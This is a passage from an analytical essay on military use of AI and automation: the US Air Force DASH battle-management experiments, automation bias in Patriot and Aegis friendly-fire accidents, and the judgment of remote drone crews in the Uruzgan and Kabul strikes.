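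### The three experiments of 2025

In DASH 1, held in April 2025, software had to identify which actions toward something on the battlefield, from attacking it to rescuing or resupplying it, were possible, permissible and desirable. Fuel and range largely determine what is possible, but deciding what is desirable takes judgment. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that crews with the software made decisions seven times as fast on average. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same rate of error. It therefore produced less than 1.5 times as many valid solutions per problem, and most of the gain came from responding to more problems.

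Every crew did the unaided run first, so they had already practiced by the time they used the software. That practice could explain part of the seven-fold gain, though hardly all of it. Giving half the crews the software first would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the software.

In DASH 2, in July, six companies and an Air Force team wrote software to choose the best weapon for a target that someone had already identified. The software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and 30 times as many options as people did, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The software was about as accurate as people. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time, and the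 Air Force thought a single correction would have raised that above 90 per cent.

Officials gave different figures for speed. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the software was 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the same team, said that crews took about 16 minutes to produce three plans, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates from Claude's figures that the software was 400 times faster per plan.

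None of these figures clearly includes the time a person needs to check the output. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. Handling 20 problems in an hour leaves three minutes for each, or 0.6 seconds per solution, which is too little time for anyone to review them. The software ranked the solutions, so a hurried crew would look only at the top few, and the share of all 300 that were valid does not show how good those few were.

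Claude also said in September 2025 that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example, in which the machine chose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a cloudy day. The squadron's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, said some answers were wrong because the Air Force had not supplied weather data, which a person would have considered without being told. Claude's remark is compatible with the official finding on accuracy, because people also produce plans that don't work. But even if the machine makes errors no more often than people do, its errors may be harder to spot, because a plan with the wrong sensor looks sensible to anyone who has not checked the forecast.

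Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's programmes for such software, proposed giving it only tasks narrow enough for operators to have a sense of what the answer should look like, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*.

In DASH 3, held in September, American, Canadian and British crews and software from seven teams had to build whole courses of action, such as a long-range strike with its refuelling, jamming and reconnaissance. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their plans were workable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best program's plans were workable. The organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output.

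They retested the weakness Claude had described only partly, if at all. The simulation could not represent weather properly, so staff manually announced its effects as closed airfields or delays. A program that responds correctly to a closed airfield might still choose an infrared sensor when thick cloud would block its view.

### How fair the DASH 3 comparison was

The human crews' plans failed half the time, but the crews were not doing their normal job, according to Ohlund in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately took crews outside their training and put them under time pressure. Most knew air operations, but the problems included a drifting Navy ship and a strange electromagnetic signal. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.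 Crews also worked with unclassified substitutes for the networks and weapons data they knew.

People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of how well each missile and jammer worked. People forgot or misremembered parts of it, and the best software did not. The experiment is therefore good evidence that software handles a mass of new facts better than people do, but much weaker evidence about an experienced crew planning a familiar kind of strike.

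The software had help too, since the company with the best program had reformatted all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the program could use. The one-minute figure presumably leaves out that work. In a war, someone would have to repeat it whenever the data format changed.

The Air Force also compared the best program with people in general. If all seven programs really produced workable plans 80 per cent of the time, and judges scored 30 plans from each, luck alone would lift the highest score to about 90 per cent. That effect is too small to explain the gap between 48 and 97 per cent, and the best program's score matters because an air force would naturally buy that program. Still, a fair comparison would choose the best program on one set of problems and score it on another, or compare the best program with the best crew.

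The Air Force appears not to have published how many people took part in DASH 3, how many plans it scored, or who judged them. If the judges knew which plans came from software, they might have been biased for or against those plans. The 805th Combat Training Squadron, which hosts the experiments and entered its own programming team, also analyses the results. Outsiders cannot check the figures, though none of this suggests that they are false.

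The Air Force says crews would use such a program, but no score seems to have been published for crews who used the best one. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the output "80% solutions" that gave her crew something to build on. It is unknown whether the crew's changes improved the plans. Rejecting a good plan does little harm when the next on the list is probably good too, so a careful reviewer risks less here than when she overrules software about whether an aircraft is hostile. Editing is riskier, because a crew that does not understand jamming could remove the one jammer that made a plan work.

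Ohlund expects the crew's role to shrink. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he describes a person in the loop as someone who helps create the decision. When a person is on the loop, he says, the computer makes, ranks and sequences all the recommendations, and the person makes some final decisions. By the usual definition, that person is still in the loop because the action needs her approval. But Ohlund's distinction describes a real change, since she keeps the authority to choose but no longer works out the options.

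### The rounds of 2026

A larger experiment in May 2026, called MASH, linked the three tasks of 2025, so that one company's program passed its results to another's. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that early trends again showed much faster decisions but that analysis was continuing. Captain Adam Sochia estimated that his team could finish five or six taskings in the time one had taken a week earlier, though the team had also gained a week's practice and the programs had changed. Airmen and Space Force personnel told the developers sitting behind them what was wrong, and the quantity and quality of plans rose in the second week, according to Henley in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*.

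Joining programs together also makes an error more likely. If each of three programs is right 97 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three are right 91 per cent of the time. Across all 13 battle management decisions, the figure falls to 67 per cent. People could raise it by checking the work between steps, but each check uses up some of the time saved.

Another DASH followed in July. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley describes scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed partway through, and Ohlund said that crews faced ambiguous problems with trade-offs and no perfect answer. Such problems require much more judgment than matching a weapon to a target. They are also harder to score, and Henley gives no figures for speed or validity.

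The same squadron separately tests software that is closer to entering service. In November 2025, it worked with officers from other services and four allied countries, using Palantir's programs to replan missions and help choose weapons in dynamic targeting, according to DefenseScoop's *Latest Air Force capstone tests AI, joint integration for battle management*.

### More plans and more varied plans

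Zall hopes that software will do most of the computing and leave people more time for moral decisions and creative solutions. The DASH figures do not show whether that happens, because they measure how many plans were produced and whether they would work. A workable plan can still be exactly what the enemy expects. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, warns against relying on such measures and compares them to the American body counts in Vietnam, which recorded enemy dead while the United States was losing the war.

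A long list of plans can contain little variety. Suppose software offers 300 plans for one target. In 270 of them, bombers attack from the west with small differences in timing, and in the other 30, a ship fires missiles. Ecologists measure the variety of species in a forest by squaring each species' share, adding the squares and dividing one by the total. For these 300 plans, the formula gives 1/(0.9² + 0.1²), or about 1.2 distinct approaches. A crew that thought of only three plans, each with a different approach, would score 3.

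Software can also suggest options that people overlook. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said after DASH 2 that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft such as the RC-135. A satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. He valued the software because it proposed options he would not have considered. This is one sergeant's impression, but the benefit is plausible because training teaches people to default to familiar equipment.

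Civilian experiments have found that AI can improve each person's ideas while making a group's ideas more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, had about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from the language model GPT-4. Readers rated stories about 8 per cent more novel than unaided ones when the writers could see up to five of these ideas, and the least creative writers gained most. But the assisted stories resembled one another more. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, combined 28 studies and found the same pattern. People with AI did better by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the diversity of their ideas fell by 0.86 standard deviations.

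These results may not carry over to air planning. Stories have few constraints, but fuel, range and air defences rule out most battle plans, so staffs working without AI may already come up with similar ideas. The type of software also matters. A program that works through every combination of weapon and route may find some that a language model, which learns from what people have written, would seldom propose.

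Similar plans can also be worth having if they are good enough. Suppose a workable plan succeeds 90 per cent of the time when it surprises the enemy and 40 per cent when it does not, and an unworkable plan always fails. Staffs with software mostly take its top suggestion, so the enemy guesses their approach 80 per cent of the time. Unaided staffs vary among three approaches, so the enemy guesses right a third of the time.

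| Who plans | Plans that work | Enemy guesses right | Plans that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffs with software | 97% | 80% | 49% |
| Unaided staffs, unfamiliar problem | 48% | 33% | 35% |
| Unaided staffs, familiar problem | 80% | 33% | 59% |

The first two rows use the workability figures from DASH 3, and the rest are assumptions. Software does better than people on an unfamiliar problem despite being predictable, but worse on a familiar one, where people make fewer mistakes. Software could also avoid being predictable by choosing at random among its good plans, which people do badly. Choosing routes this way would have helped the planners who kept sending B-52s to Hanoi by the same route.

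### AI on both sides of a wargame

Wargames, in which staffs play out a conflict against an opposing team, would ordinarily show an air force that its plans had become predictable. The Air Force now wants to use AI in wargames too. In November 2025 it asked companies for software agents that could represent every entity in a game and play against people or one another. A year later Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's studies and analysis, said it would use the same planning tools for the American side and the enemy (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*).

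If one model plans for both sides, the mock enemy may anticipate the Americans' actions exactly and behave as the Americans expect. American staffs would then practise against their own habits. Niewood recognises that real adversaries may think differently and has suggested building personas of individual commanders and operators.

Earlier language models were poor at playing a character. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models broadly agreed but differed on particular actions. However, telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the players did. Newer models may do better. The Air Force could check by asking a model to play a commander whose past decisions are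 in Air Force records but were kept out of the model's training.

### A test of inventiveness

To learn whether software makes planners more or less inventive, the Air Force would have to randomly assign crews to plan without software, to plan with it, or to write their own plan before seeing the software's. Each crew would face familiar and unfamiliar problems. Judges who did not know where a plan came from would score its quality. Researchers would measure how many distinct approaches each crew considered and how similar the crews' final plans were. They would also hide some bad plans among the software's suggestions to see who noticed.

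The plans would then face human opponents who had studied earlier plans from the same group. If the opponents got steadily better at beating crews with the software, but not crews without it, the software would have made its users predictable. If the assisted plans looked alike but kept winning, the similarity would not matter much. Six months later, the researchers could take the software away and give every crew a new problem. Crews that had relied on it might think of fewer approaches than before, or they might have picked up some of its ideas, as Mucheberger did with satellites.

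## Accident reports from automated air defence

Air defence crews have faced such a test by accident, when an automated system that had given many right answers gave a wrong one with live missiles on the launcher. Armed forces automated air defence early because crews have so little time. A cruise missile flying at 600 miles an hour covers 10 miles a minute. If a ship's radar first detects it 15 miles away, the crew has 90 seconds to identify it and shoot it down. If ten missiles arrive together, the crew has nine seconds for each.

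The two American systems with the best-documented accidents are Patriot, which the Army has used since the early 1980s, and Aegis, the radar and weapons control system on Navy cruisers and destroyers. Each can track many objects at once and fire with little human help.

### The British Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when an American Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members.

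The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot's computer classifies each object by its flight path and other features and shows the results as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the icon indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at the crew. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically with a code. They got no answer and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

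The RAF board found weaknesses at nearly every step. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery lacked the codes for a second, simpler kind of IFF, though these might not have helped if the aircraft's equipment had no power. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace picture.

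The board said the crew had about a minute to decide. John Hawley, a researcher at the Army Research Laboratory, says they had less than ten seconds. The board and Hawley may have measured from different moments, but the difference affects how one judges the crew, because a minute might have been long enough to call the neighbouring battery.

The board also thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. This is easier to say now that everyone knows the track was an aircraft. If it had been a missile, waiting could have killed the crew. Investigators judging a rule that tells crews to wait would have to consider every track it would apply to, including real missiles.

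American investigators attributed more of the accident to the aircraft. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), Central Command concluded that the failed transponder had led Patriot to misidentify the Tornado. The British board agreed that the Patriot crew had followed the rules, but it counted the rules, the computer's criteria and the crew's training among the causes.

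The crew launched the missile, so the machine had not displaced them. But under their rules, the computer's label and the missing IFF reply were enough to justify firing, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. Although they had the authority to decide, they had little reason to doubt what they saw and little information to check it against.

### The Navy F/A-18 and the odds of error

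In April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a 2004 Washington Post story in the AI Incident Database. Adding people to a decision does little to prevent such an error if they all accept the same wrong classification.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It found there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed. But it also reported how often Patriot had succeeded and how many friendly aircraft had been flying, which accident reports rarely do. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Over the same 30 days,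 coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

American Patriot units therefore shot at friendly aircraft in two of 11 engagements, or 18 per cent. But two errors in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,500. Software that is right about 99.995 per cent of friendly flights can still be wrong nearly a fifth of the times it reports a missile, because there are so many more friendly flights than missiles. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the software had made the same two mistakes, only 0.2 per cent of the engagements would have been against friendly aircraft. (Sorties are a rough measure of the chances for error, since some flights passed several batteries and others passed none.)

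A crew's trust in the label should therefore have depended on how many missiles the enemy was firing. The board described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic and said the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It thought such a design would be needed against heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to a war with thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile. It recommended giving operators more control.

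### Supervisors whom nobody had trained to question the system

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air and missile defence centre, asked for a study of how the Army had got into this position. He was worried about what he called operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, describes what he and his colleagues found. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.)

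Patriot's first crews operated it much as earlier crews had operated older missiles. Over 25 years, upgrades moved more of the work to software, until the crew's main job was to supervise it. The developers paid little attention to what work remained for the crew, whether people could do it, or how to train them for it. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified objects, but this information did not reach the training courses. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the errors and never tested whether they could.

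Patriot crews practised routines. The Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and called the system too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. The Army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key posts. Hawley warns against blaming the operators, who largely did what the Army had taught them.

Patriot officers may also have lost skills. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army said that Patriot officers had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". This is an official admission rather than a measurement, and it attributes the loss more to a narrow mission than to the software.

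In 2005 and 2006 the Army prepared and tested its first remedy, new software and a larger command post, partly because it no longer thought two people in a van should decide when to fire. The test unit completed its training events but did not reach the required standard, and friendly-fire incidents during the test were still far too common. The Army had tried to give people more control without making sure they could use it.

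Hawley's explanation is persuasive because it draws on test reports from before the accidents as well as on the inquiries. But he was explaining two failures in hindsight, and crews with the same training also made nine successful engagements. His evidence shows that the Army missed warnings, but it does not show that the accidents were inevitable.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. For the next three minutes and 45 seconds, one team in the ship's command centre was busy with the gunboats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. The crew mistook the approaching airliner for an F-14 fighter preparing to attack. ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) recounts that the airliner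 did not answer radio warnings and that the ship fired two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares his findings with the first public account, from Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crowe had said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour, outside its usual air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing inside the corridor at no more than 475 miles an hour. It was also sending a civilian IFF code, which officials had believed was military.

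Aegis gave the crew largely correct data, but somebody still had to infer from them that the aircraft was an airliner. The ship's radar measured the aircraft's position, height and speed, but it could not tell an Airbus from an F-14. The civilian code did not settle the question either, because military aircraft can send one too. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin are among the writers who go too far by saying that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that Aegis had worked as designed, and suggested that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone.

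The Vincennes's crew misread accurate information from Aegis during a gunfight and gave the captain a false report. They did not reject a recommendation, so they overrode the machine only in a loose sense, and the case is a poor example of algorithm aversion. Aegis left them to draw a conclusion from the facts, whereas Patriot presented its crew with a conclusion they had little means of checking.

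The machine may still have contributed, since a system can hold the right data but display them in a way that is hard to read under pressure. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify the displays that showed critical information about approaching targets.

The Navy was also judging its own equipment, which is a reason to read its verdict on Aegis with care. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that naval leaders had feared for the reputation of the already controversial system before leaks indicated that the inquiry blamed its operators. However, the Navy's findings also contradicted the chairman's public account.

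### Army and Navy practice

In their 2024 study for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare how the Army uses Patriot with how the Navy uses Aegis. They argue that an organisation's doctrine and training can encourage or restrain automation bias, and that the Army leaned towards trusting the system while the Navy kept more control with its people. Hawley's account supports what they say about the Army. In its planned remedy, the Army modelled the new command post on the combat information centre of a Navy Aegis cruiser, where a larger team shares the work.

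The contrast rests on very few accidents, and the two services do different jobs. A later case also casts doubt on the Navy's approach. On the night of 21 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet whose crew had just ejected, and the second narrowly missed the other jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge of the strike group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

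The jets appeared on the Gettysburg's screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing such missiles and drones at the strike group that night. The ship's IFF was not working properly, which the crew on watch did not know, and the data link that shares aircraft positions had also been failing. As with the Tornado, the lack of a friendly signal made a friendly aircraft look like an enemy, but on the Gettysburg people rather than software mistook the aircraft for missiles.

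The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that investigators called the captain's decision wrong, given all the information available to him. He had lost awareness of the situation, and his team could not help him regain it. The cruiser had operated with the rest of the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning the crew did not press their doubts hard enough. The IFF software problem also affected other ships, and the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults after the incident.

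| Accident | What the system indicated | What the crew concluded | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile, no IFF reply | Accepted the label | 2 |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Ballistic missile | Accepted the label | 1 |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Climbing aircraft with a civilian code, type not shown | F-14 about to attack | 290 |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Unknown aircraft | Anti-ship missiles | 0 |

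A human check failed in all four cases. But the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times before the Gettysburg fired on the jets, and over 30 American warships took part in the fighting. At times during that fighting, a watch officer may have looked again at an unknown track and held fire. Nobody investigates an aircraft that lands safely, so the best examples of people using judgment to correct a machine are probably missing from the record.

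### Friendly fire in the war with Iran

The war with Iran has added at least four American fighters to the list, but no completed investigation appears to be public. Three F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests a missile battery, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the incident who suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, still listed the three jets under friendly fire without giving a cause.

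Three days after the losses, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) treated them as a warning about AI and favoured the theory that a Patriot was responsible. It offered no evidence that AI was involved and conceded that the cause might never be known. If a Kuwaiti pilot fired, the case may have little to do with automated air defence.

An F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports Central Command's preliminary finding that another American aircraft had targeted it by mistake. The pilot survived, and the full investigation continues. Central Command has not said what the other crew saw on their displays, whether they checked the F-16's identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, or whether software had labelled it as hostile.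 Without those details, the case is not evidence for or against automation.

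## Remotely piloted aircraft and the judgment of distant crews

In some of the air defence accidents, a person made a wrong decision after a machine gave them a wrong label. The crew of a remotely piloted aircraft make the decisions themselves, but thousands of miles from the people they are watching. If they judge badly, the distance may be the cause, or a crew in a cockpit might have made the same mistake.

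Automation plays a small part in remotely piloted aircraft. Kreuzer writes in *Examining Future Of Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles And Remotely Piloted Aircraft* that it generally covers routine flying and keeping the aircraft under control when the link fails. In software-flown fighters, by contrast, the software selects the manoeuvres.

### What a remote crew can see

The Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, had a similar crew, and its mission intelligence coordinator watched the same video as the others from a nearby room, according to HuffPost's *Kill Chain*. In Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, the geographer Derek Gregory writes that a crew at Kandahar launched the aircraft using a direct radio link and handed it to a crew in Nevada, who controlled it through a satellite, a relay station in Germany and a cable under the Atlantic.

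Communications satellites of this kind orbit about 22,000 miles up, so a signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to go up and come down. The picture reaches Nevada at least that late, and the crew's response takes as long to return. In that half second, a truck going 30 miles an hour moves about 22 feet. Processing the video adds more delay. The delay matters when a sensor operator is holding a laser on a moving truck, but it cannot explain a mistake that develops over several hours.

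The camera's narrow view is a more likely cause of such mistakes. CNAS (2018) describes the "soda straw" problem, in which crews see a small area in high definition but miss the surroundings that would help them understand it. Extra analysts do not widen the view, because they all watch the same picture.

Those analysts help a crew understand a scene. Cullen's MIT doctoral thesis, *The MQ-9 Reaper remotely piloted aircraft*, describes how crews spread over several places represent, transform and pass on information to find and kill targets. He finds that experience, skill, social relations and trust in automation all shape the work. A crew's knowledge therefore depends partly on how faithfully people relay what they see. For example, an analyst may type that she has seen a child, a crew member may read this out and add his own doubt, and the pilot may then report a "possible" child by radio.

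Distance might also make killing easier. *The Distance Paradox*, an RAF study of Reaper crews, describes how physical and psychological distance from the enemy grew together as weapons developed. Reaper crews may not fit that pattern, because they can watch one man through a good camera all day.

### Why ground controllers prefer a pilot overhead

Macdonald and Schneider's *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (2018) discusses their survey of about 450 American ground controllers and observers, who direct air strikes in support of troops. When asked whether they would want a crewed or an uncrewed aircraft in various combat scenarios, respondents tended to prefer crewed aircraft and to regard drones as riskier. Some gave the drones' narrow camera view as a reason, and some pictured remote pilots as coffee-drinking gamers with no emotional tie to the troops.

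The survey distinguishes confidence, the belief that an aircraft can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it. A controller might believe that a Reaper could hit the target and still ask for a crewed jet.

In War on the Rocks, Jon Askonas and Colby Howard objected that the respondents may have had little experience with drones. The average respondent had used uncrewed aircraft in only 20 per cent of the strikes and other missions they had controlled. But those with more experience were only slightly keener on drones, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. Personal contact may matter more. Controllers had spoken by phone to the crew beforehand in 30 per cent of cases with crewed aircraft and 13 per cent with remotely piloted ones. The share preferring drones was twice as high among those who had more contact than average with remote pilots, but a gap that large would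 appear about 11 times in 100 if contact made no difference.

Macdonald and Schneider recruited people through other respondents, so their sample may not represent all controllers. They finished in early 2015, and Askonas and Howard point to later demand for Predators and Reapers in the battle for Raqqa. Their evidence is a commander quoted in an Air Force news release, and a commander might also want a Reaper because it can stay overhead for hours.

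None of this measures how well remote crews judge, and Macdonald and Schneider say they were not testing whether the controllers' perceptions were accurate. David Deptula, writing for the Mitchell Institute (2021), argues that a camera or missile has the same effect whichever kind of aircraft carries it. But a 2013 study by Larry Lewis, which Geographical Imaginations cites, found that drone strikes in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011 were ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by conventional aircraft.

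The difference is striking, but drones released only about 5 per cent of the coalition's bombs and missiles in those years, and commanders may have sent them against different kinds of target. Sorting strikes by the aircraft that fired also hides cases in which a drone crew supplied the information and somebody else attacked.

### Uruzgan, February 2010

One such case is the best-documented drone operation. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, called it the only one whose details were public. Before dawn on 21 February 2010, American special forces and Afghan troops landed at Khod, a village in Uruzgan province, to look for a bomb factory. They intercepted radio calls for Taliban fighters to gather. A gunship's crew spotted vehicles a few miles north, and when the gunship ran low on fuel, a Predator crew in Nevada took over watching them.

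The three vehicles eventually held more than 30 civilians, including students, shopkeepers and people with medical appointments. They were travelling together for protection from the Taliban.

Gregory's *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, on Geographical Imaginations, uses the Army's file to trace the next hours. Video analysts in Florida could send the crew typed messages but could not speak to the troops at Khod. At 5:36 am they reported at least one child. The sensor operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot asked why the analysts were so quick to report children but not rifles. The pilot told the ground controller about two "possible children". About two hours later the crew described them as early teenagers, and the analysts then revised their count to one adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

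Shortly before seven, two American jets flew over and the vehicles turned west, away from a direct route to Khod. The crew and the controller considered whether the vehicles were circling round to attack. The analysts wrote that they seemed to be leaving and were too far away to be outflanking anyone, but the crew never passed this on. When an investigator later asked the controller what the travellers could have done to prevent the attack, he said they could have gone north.

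By then, hardly anything could have cleared the passengers. When the crew saw no weapons, it assumed the passengers had hidden them. But if seeing a rifle is evidence of an attack, a careful search that finds no rifle must be at least slight evidence against an attack.

Holder attributes this partly to the rules of engagement. The crew looked for what would make a strike permissible (weapons, men of fighting age and a threatening manoeuvre) and never seriously asked whether the people were fighters. He does not accuse them of knowingly targeting civilians, and he accepts that one case cannot show how common the habit is.

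At 8:46 two crewed Army helicopters destroyed the vehicles, 21 kilometres from Khod. The strike killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, concluded that the Predator crew had ignored or downplayed signs that the vehicles were not an attacking force. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) quotes him calling the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional".

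The crew's commanding officer objected that the controller had been eager for a strike before the crew arrived. Gregory thinks both men were partly right, because the people the crew joined already believed in the threat and the crew then strengthened that belief. McHale also blamed headquarters for failing to give the ground commander the evidence that the vehicles were harmless.

Another mistake was in the request for helicopters. The ground commander made it as a precaution, but it reached the crews as "troops in contact", meaning that soldiers were already fighting. They took off believing that the team was about to be overrun, and without access to the Predator's video. The ground commander had wanted helicopters because they could identify people better than fast jets. Yet these crews were the closest to the vehicles and still attacked them, so distance cannot be the whole explanation.

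### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a Reaper fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans at the airport. General Kenneth McKenzie, who headed Central Command, said that in the 36 hours before the strike his people had received more than 60 reports of imminent threats, many of which mentioned a white Corolla (U.S. Central Command, 2021).

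As many as six Reapers were watching a compound that the Americans linked to Islamic State when such a car arrived at 8:52 am. They followed it for eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group and spent the day collecting a laptop, giving colleagues lifts and fetching water. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) draws on 66 pages of Central Command's inquiry to show how analysts interpreted these errands.

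| Strike | What people saw on video | What they inferred | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uruzgan | Passengers stopping to pray | Taliban behaviour | Ordinary dawn prayer |
| Uruzgan | Vehicles turning west | An attack from the side | A journey to the main road |
| Kabul | Men loading the car carefully | Explosives | Water for Ahmadi's family |
| Kabul | A winding route | Evasion of surveillance | Errands and lifts for colleagues |

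Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, interviewed 29 people about the strike. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), which summarizes his findings, attributes the strike to execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. He found no violation of law. He thought the original intelligence was probably sound and that the error lay in connecting it to that car and house, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*. Attackers did fire rockets at the airport the next day from near the suspect compound, and journalists identified their vehicle as a white Toyota.

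A long watch can make such an error worse. Suppose analysts begin with a 1 per cent chance that a car belongs to attackers. They treat each ambiguous act, such as handing over a bag, as something an attacker is twice as likely to do as anyone else. Each act doubles the odds, so ten of them raise the odds from 1:99 to 1,024:99, and the analysts are 91 per cent sure that the car belongs to attackers. If an aid worker would have been just as likely to do all ten things, the chance is still 1 per cent.

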